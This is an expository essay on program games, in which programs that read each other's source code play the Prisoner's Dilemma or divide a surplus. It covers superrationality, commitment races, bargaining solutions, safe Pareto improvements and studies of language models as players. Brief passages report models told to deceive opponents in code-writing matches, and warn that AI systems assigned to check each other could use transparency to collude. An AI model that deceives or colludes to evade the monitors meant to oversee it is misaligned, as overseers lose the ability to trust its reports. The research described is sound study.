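The case for cooperating is older than the literature on program games. Barasz and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote Howard's comparison with two good students who are given the same arithmetic problem and so must reach the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". The argument is simplest for exact copies. The only reason to defect is to get 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. But a program can get 5 or 0 only if the copies act differently, and identical deterministic programs with the same input always act the same way.

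In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell turned this reasoning into a program that cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". Against an exact copy of itself, the program can prove this without Löb's theorem, because both halves of the statement are the same claim. A causal decision theorist can justify submitting this program, since the choice of program affects what the other program does.

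Once the copies are running, however, the causal theorist sees cooperation as a gift. It raises the other copy's payoff by 3 or 4 and lowers the giver's by 2 or 1, depending on whether the other copy cooperates or defects. The other copy will probably cooperate too, but it would have done so anyway. Two causal copies therefore both defect and get 1 each, which is the most either could get given what the other did. On this view, the poor result for the pair doesn't show that either of them chose badly.

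The game theorist Ken Binmore, who rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, thought a rational player should be able to exploit bad play and should not simply assume that opponents reason the same way. Otherwise, the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too.

That is a good objection to superrationality among people. It is hard to know how similarly even a brother reasons, as Oesterheld says in the interview, whereas running two copies of the same program is routine. Binmore's objection is much weaker between exact copies, because if the opponent plays badly, so does the agent. Identical code does not refute the causal theorist's point about the gift, just as a perfect predictor does not refute the same point when two-boxers make it about the extra $1,000.

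As in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent may cooperate if it might be a simulation. Suppose it faces Oesterheld's simulating program, expects any other instance of itself to cooperate, and wants the original to do well whichever instance it is. The simulating program runs a copy of it with probability $1-e$, so under the thirding rule for self-locating beliefs, the agent is the copy with probability $(1-e)/(2-e)$. If it is the copy, defecting lowers the original's payoff by 3. If it is the original, defecting raises its payoff by 2. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when $3(1-e) \ge 2$, or again $e \le 1/3$. The running program's choice then matches its owner's. Against FairBot, which never runs its opponent, the causal agent doesn't have this reason to cooperate.

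### Cooperation when the code is only partly visible

In a November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information the programs need about each other. They started with eight programs that can read each other fully, including FairBot with a limit on proof length, the reversed program, and programs that simulate their opponents. They proved the outcome of every pairing in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Two of FairBot's pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be, so the researchers proved what follows from each possible answer.

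The researchers used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With full transparency, the library has equilibria in which the programs always cooperate and equilibria in which they always defect. In another equilibrium, both owners choose at random among three programs, and the programs both cooperate 11 times out of 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each owner submits FairBot at least one time in nine. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and all of these populations ended up cooperating fully.

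They then made the programs partly opaque. Each program receives only a signal that gives the probability of each program it might be facing. It cooperates if the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with add up to at least a certain threshold, called its caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (the signal gives no information) to 1 (it identifies the program).

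Cooperation appears suddenly as transparency increases. When the signals depend on how similarly the programs behave and caution is 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 is enough, or 0.07 if the signals depend on the similarity of the programs' code. Programs that require certainty cooperate only at full transparency.

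The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs and depend on one answer to the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but no single threshold separates it from defection. Duclaux and colleagues don't think more cooperation is always good, because AI systems assigned to check each other might use transparency to collude.

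### Language models as players

Language models can now write programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, from December 2025, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models understand such code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and still 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a random string.

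They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players in a series of ten matches. In each match, the two programs could read each other's code and played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing each new program, the model saw the opponent's previous one. They told some players only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

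The deceptive players wrote more programs that tried to exploit or mislead the other player, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The honest players lost only a moderate amount to the others. In a model of a population where successful types spread, either honest or deceptive players could take over and remain stable.

The experiment provides little evidence about cooperation in a single round. In a ten-round match, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code, and the players seem to have discovered this. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The programs also became simpler over time, often ending up as variants of tit for tat.

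Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues come closer to the case of the two copies in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026). They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and then asked it to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model played ten times at each level of similarity.

When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity, began to cooperate fully somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, less often above that, and never at 100%.

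The models' written reasoning suggests that most of them cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify this reasoning. It found superrational arguments in up to 96% of cases at high similarity, and rarely found concern for the total payoff. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker beyond its control, as causal decision theory does.

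Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. This leaves open what the other player would do if it didn't match them. Most assumed that it would defect, while a few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better above a similarity of 1/3 under the first assumption, but only above 5/7 under the second. A similarity score alone therefore does not determine what an evidential agent should do.

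Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores by comparing the models' answers to sets of test questions. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation when the scores came from questions about moral choices or personality, but almost always defected when the scores came from very difficult exam questions, on which they often disagreed.

But the source of a score had little effect on the models' choices. When the researchers said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded it, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Matching coin tosses are no evidence about what the other player will choose, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend defecting. Some of the cooperation in these experiments is therefore a response to the word "similar" that none of the theories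 supports.

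## Two programs that read each other and must divide a surplus

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both owners prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so their programs only have to make cooperation safe. Owners dividing ten dollars also disagree about which outcome to aim for, because every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Suppose each owner submits a program that reads the other's source code and then writes a demand, under the rules of the game with Ann's slip.

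### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

A *folk theorem* shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Tennenholtz proved one for program games in 2004, and Adam Kalai and three colleagues proved another in 2010. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld's summary of such results in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself. In the ten-dollar game, each player can guarantee itself only zero, because the other can always demand 10, so every division can be an equilibrium outcome.

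The proof is a recipe that extends the exact-copy program from the Prisoner's Dilemma. To enforce a division of 9 and 1, both owners submit the same text:

1. If the other program's code is identical to this code, demand 9 as player 1 or 1 as player 2.
2. Otherwise, demand 10.

An owner who submits anything else faces a demand of 10 and gets nothing, so neither owner gains by switching. The same argument applies if the first line assigns 5 and 5, or 1 and 9.

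Both owners use the same program text because two different programs could not quote each other in full, since each would have to be longer than the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by having players choose general commitment devices instead of computer programs, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) explains.

A division of 9 and 1 doesn't require programs that read code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the ordinary game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium, so one owner can submit "always demand 9" and the other "always demand 1". Reading code gives the owners more equilibria to choose between, but in this game most of the added ones waste money. For example, two demands of 4 are unstable in the ordinary game because either player could ask for 6, but the recipe can enforce 4 and 4, or even 1 and 1, when programs read each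 other.

The recipe also relies on a punishment that costs the punisher money. Suppose the owners had settled on 5 each, but one submits a program that always demands 6. The other program then demands 10 and gets nothing, when it could have demanded 4 and received it. A program that calculated its causal expected utility after reading the code would take the 4, just as a causal responder accepts a low offer in the ultimatum game. The punishment deters an owner from demanding more only if the other owner's program is sure to carry it out.

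### Two programs that both insist on 6

If both owners submit "always demand 6", both get nothing, even though each program has a complete and accurate copy of the other. This isn't an equilibrium, because either owner could have earned 4 by submitting "always demand 4". But the folk theorem doesn't explain how owners who choose separately would reach an equilibrium.

The clash need not come from carelessness either. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe beliefs that lead to it. In the ten-dollar game, their example would involve a flexible program that demands 4 if the other's code is "always demand 6", and demands 6 against everything else. Suppose an owner thinks the other side will submit the flexible program with probability $b$, and will otherwise submit "always demand 6". Submitting "always demand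 6" is then worth $6b$ on average, and no other program can get more than 4. Insisting on 6 is therefore better when

$$6b>4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If both owners are this optimistic, they both insist. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

### The race to commit first

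*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the wish to commit first can produce such clashes. The argument concerns agents that look only at the consequences of their options and ignore how those options arose. Such an agent gives in to a demand that is already fixed, so others benefit from fixing their demands before they learn about its demand. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw out their wheels without seeing the other do it, they crash.

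The ten-dollar game can be turned into a race by giving each owner two options. One is to fix a demand of 9 without reading the other's code, and the other is to read the code and take whatever is left. Assume that two readers split the money equally. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Other fixes 9 | Other reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fixes 9** | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **Agent reads** | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

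If the other side fixes its demand at 9 with probability $f$, fixing is worth $9(1-f)$ and reading is worth $5(1-f)+f = 5-4f$, so fixing is better whenever $f$ is below 0.8. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each fixes its demand 80% of the time. Both therefore fix, and get nothing, 64% of the time. They average $1.80 each, whereas two readers would get $5 each.

The race does the most damage when winning it brings a large share. If the fixed demand is $6 instead of $9, each side fixes its demand only 20% of the time, they clash 4% of the time, and each side averages $4.80.

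Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not foresee the clash and choose a more careful commitment, because they are under pressure to commit before they have finished thinking. All of them would benefit from learning more first, but each can gain by committing before the others do. Very capable agents could therefore be bound by choices they made when they knew much less. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious, but thinks it needs more study because programs can make binding commitments far more easily than people can.

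### What "first" means when nobody communicates

Suppose one owner finishes a program on Monday that demands whatever the other program leaves. On Tuesday another owner, who has not seen it, finishes a program that always demands 9. The Tuesday program gets 9 and the Monday program gets 1. The split therefore depends on which program's demand responds to the other's, not on which program was finished first. Kokotajlo makes a similar point by giving each agent its own timeline of learning, in which it yields to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses.

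If only one program's demand depends on the other's, the program it depends on is effectively first, even if the two never exchange a message. But some pairs have no first program. If both always demand $9, neither demand depends on the other. If both demand whatever the other leaves, each demand depends on the other, and every division of the $10 is consistent with their rules. In that second case, reading the code doesn't settle what either will demand, even if the programs have some way to halt.

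Kokotajlo adds that adopting updateless choice is like making many commitments at once. An agent that adopts it early fixes its responses to demands it has not yet considered, so it joins the commitment race without announcing a demand.

### Whether to refuse to read

A program that reads a demand of 9 and gives the best response ends up with 1, like the predictor in Slepnev's game. An owner can avoid this by submitting a program that never reads the other one, provided the other owner can learn of that choice in time. In the race above, not reading is the better choice unless the other side is at least 80% likely to have fixed its demand at 9 too.

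The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed in April 2025 that an agent should not simulate the other side until it has committed. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and then claimed only that the method can stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster. Refusing to read protects an agent from the other's influence but does not make the two demands compatible, because two programs that both refuse can still both demand 9.

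An agent that can keep to a policy has less need to refuse to read the other program's code. It can read a demand of 9 and still not give way, or give way only at random, as in the remedy for stubborn robots in the ultimatum game. It can also use the code to recognise a program that will accept an even split. Refusing to read makes most sense for an agent whose owner expects it to abandon its policy once it sees the other program's demand.

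### Agreeing on Nash's solution

The programs would avoid this clash if both calculated the same division and each demanded its share. A solution is *focal* if each side expects the other to choose it. Nash's solution is a natural candidate. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal.

Nash derived this rule from four conditions. The agreement must leave no joint gain unused, and it must treat players in symmetric positions alike. It must not change when the scale of a player's utility changes, or when agreements the rule would not have chosen become unavailable.

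To see how much the last condition matters, suppose the second owner has no use for more than $6. Each values every usable dollar equally, and both get nothing if they disagree. The product of their gains is still largest at 5 × 5, so the limit doesn't change Nash's solution, which gives each side $5. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that drops this condition. It gives each owner the same fraction of the most that owner could get, which is $10 for the first and $6 for the second. That fraction is 62.5%, so the first owner gets $6.25 and the second gets $3.75.

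If the first program insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, their demands add up to $11.25 and both get nothing. Kokotajlo uses the same two rules in an example of a race that ends badly. Two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. Years later they discover that they meant different things by "fair", and their commitments lock them into a war.

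Two programs that apply Nash's solution to the same utilities and disagreement outcome will never make incompatible demands or leave money undivided. But each has to learn these figures from source code, which an owner can write to gain an advantage. Suppose the programs are dividing $10, and the second program's code values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. If the first player gets $x$ dollars, the product of the two utilities is $x\sqrt{10-x}$, which is largest when $x$ is about $6.67. The second owner therefore gets only $3.33, and would have done better to write a program that values every dollar equally, whatever the owner's own tastes.

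Nash's solution also gives no reason to accept $5 to an owner who expects the other side to yield to a demand for 6.

### Making the clash less costly

Owners who cannot agree on a division may still agree to make failure less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for *safe* Pareto improvements, which remain improvements however the players would otherwise have bargained.

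In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A country with an army can overrun one without, so sending an army dominates not sending one. The commissions therefore face this game:

| | Other demands the desert | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country demands the desert** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both commissions demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. The countries could instead tell their commissions to make any demand without armies, and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were worth −3 to each country. Each country gives this instruction only if the other does. The commissions then act on the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices they would have made with armies. But if both demand the desert unarmed, there is no war and each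 country actually gets 1. The other three outcomes keep their original payoffs.

In the equilibrium where both commissions randomise, each demands the desert with probability 1/4, so they would fight one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing these probabilities, each country can see that the change cannot make it worse off.

The guarantee assumes that the commissions never choose dominated actions and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. A commission that noticed the missing armies and became bolder would violate the second assumption. Even when both assumptions hold, the instructions do not change the division, and a country whose commission would have yielded still gets 0. Different safe improvements may also favour different sides, so the owners can disagree about which to adopt.

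The ten-dollar game has a more basic limit. Suppose each program will demand either 6 or 4. An improvement that preserves the structure of the game can only multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant. It must leave payoffs of 6 and 4 unchanged, because the outcomes (6, 4) and (4, 6) already use all the money. The only rule that does this multiplies by one and adds nothing, so a clash is still worth 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove the general version of this result for two players, even when the players can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. They also describe a way around this limit. The players can sell an outsider a security whose value depends on how the bargaining ends, which creates a safe improvement in almost any game where the total payoff varies.

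### Renegotiating after the programs clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues put the improvement into the programs themselves. In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both owners get 0. Suppose each owner's default program insists on that owner's favourite slot. The owner can wrap it in a *renegotiation program*, which works as follows:

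1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, use the default program.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the default actions.

If both programs propose slot 3 after a clash, each owner gets 1 instead of 0. But they could propose different improvements and clash again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, one that no other outcome there improves on for both sides.

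They prove that, under certain assumptions about the owners' beliefs, each owner loses nothing by using a program that supports a payoff floor. If both do so, each gets at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the Scheduling Game, the floor is 1 for each owner. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates the floor with two countries that dispute a territory worth 100, where a war would cost each 50. The worst efficient outcome for a country is to concede everything and get 0, so the programs replace the war with an outcome that gives each country at least 0.

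In the ten-dollar game, the worst efficient outcome for each player is that the other takes all ten dollars. Renegotiation of this kind therefore guarantees each player only zero, which is also what they get from a clash. It protects the owners from doing worse than if they had conceded the full ten dollars, but it doesn't secure them a share of the surplus.

The floor is hard to raise because a more generous fallback can encourage tougher bargaining. If a program offers the other side more after a clash than it would have given up by surrendering fully, the other owner has a reason to reject everything else and hold out for that offer.

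The theorem also assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly and that their owners submit them independently. Each owner must either regard its own choice of program as negligible evidence about the other's or disregard such evidence, as causal decision theorists do. The theorem therefore doesn't cover owners who reason evidentially about near-copies of themselves. It also assumes that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. That assumption is doubtful, because a program that always offers the fallback leaves its opponent with less to lose by refusing other deals.

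### Showing private information only to a program that won't misuse it

So far both sides have known what everything is worth. If one side has private information, bargaining can fail even between programs that agree on what is fair. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a dispute over territory. Country 2 may have a strong or a weak army, and it has a weak point at one of two locations. Inspectors from country 1 could verify the army's strength, but they would also find the weak point.

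Suppose the territory is worth 10 and a war costs each side 1. If country 2 wins 80% of the time when strong and 20% when weak, war is worth 7 to it when strong and 1 when weak. Country 1 makes one offer. Both types would accept 7, which leaves country 1 with 3, but only the weak type would accept 1. If there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong, offering 1 is worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7 to country 1. Country 1 therefore offers 1, and the strong type fights.

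A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength. But suppose a surprise attack on the weak point raises country 1's payoff by a further 1 and lowers country 2's by a further 3, while an attack on the wrong location lowers country 1's payoff by 2. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, but it will attack once its inspectors have found the weak point. Country 2 would then get 7 − 3 = 4, less than the 7 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

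Country 2's program can be written to reveal its information only if country 1's program will offer a strong opponent 8 and not exploit the weak point. Against a strong opponent, country 1 then gets 2 instead of 1, and country 2 gets 8 instead of 7. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for programs that disclose information conditionally. Every efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure without cooperating can be an equilibrium, including outcomes that would give a player a reason to lie if it could.

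The simplest version of their device recognises only its exact counterparts. They also give a more flexible version that extends Oesterheld's simulating program. With a 1% chance of unconditional cooperation at each level and a maximum payoff of 10, a player can gain at most about 0.20 by deviating.

This assumes that disclosure is truthful and that a program can show how it makes decisions without exposing its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code that makes decisions from the code that contains secrets, or letting copies of both programs inspect each other in a sealed environment that erases itself if a copy tries to send out forbidden information. They acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise objects that revealing source code may be impractical,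 and that different commitment systems may not work together.

Even full disclosure does not determine how the surplus is divided. Once both sides know that country 2 is strong, any split that gives it between 7 and 9 is at least as good for both as war. If country 2's program accepts no less than 8.5 and country 1's program offers at most 7.5, the countries still fight.
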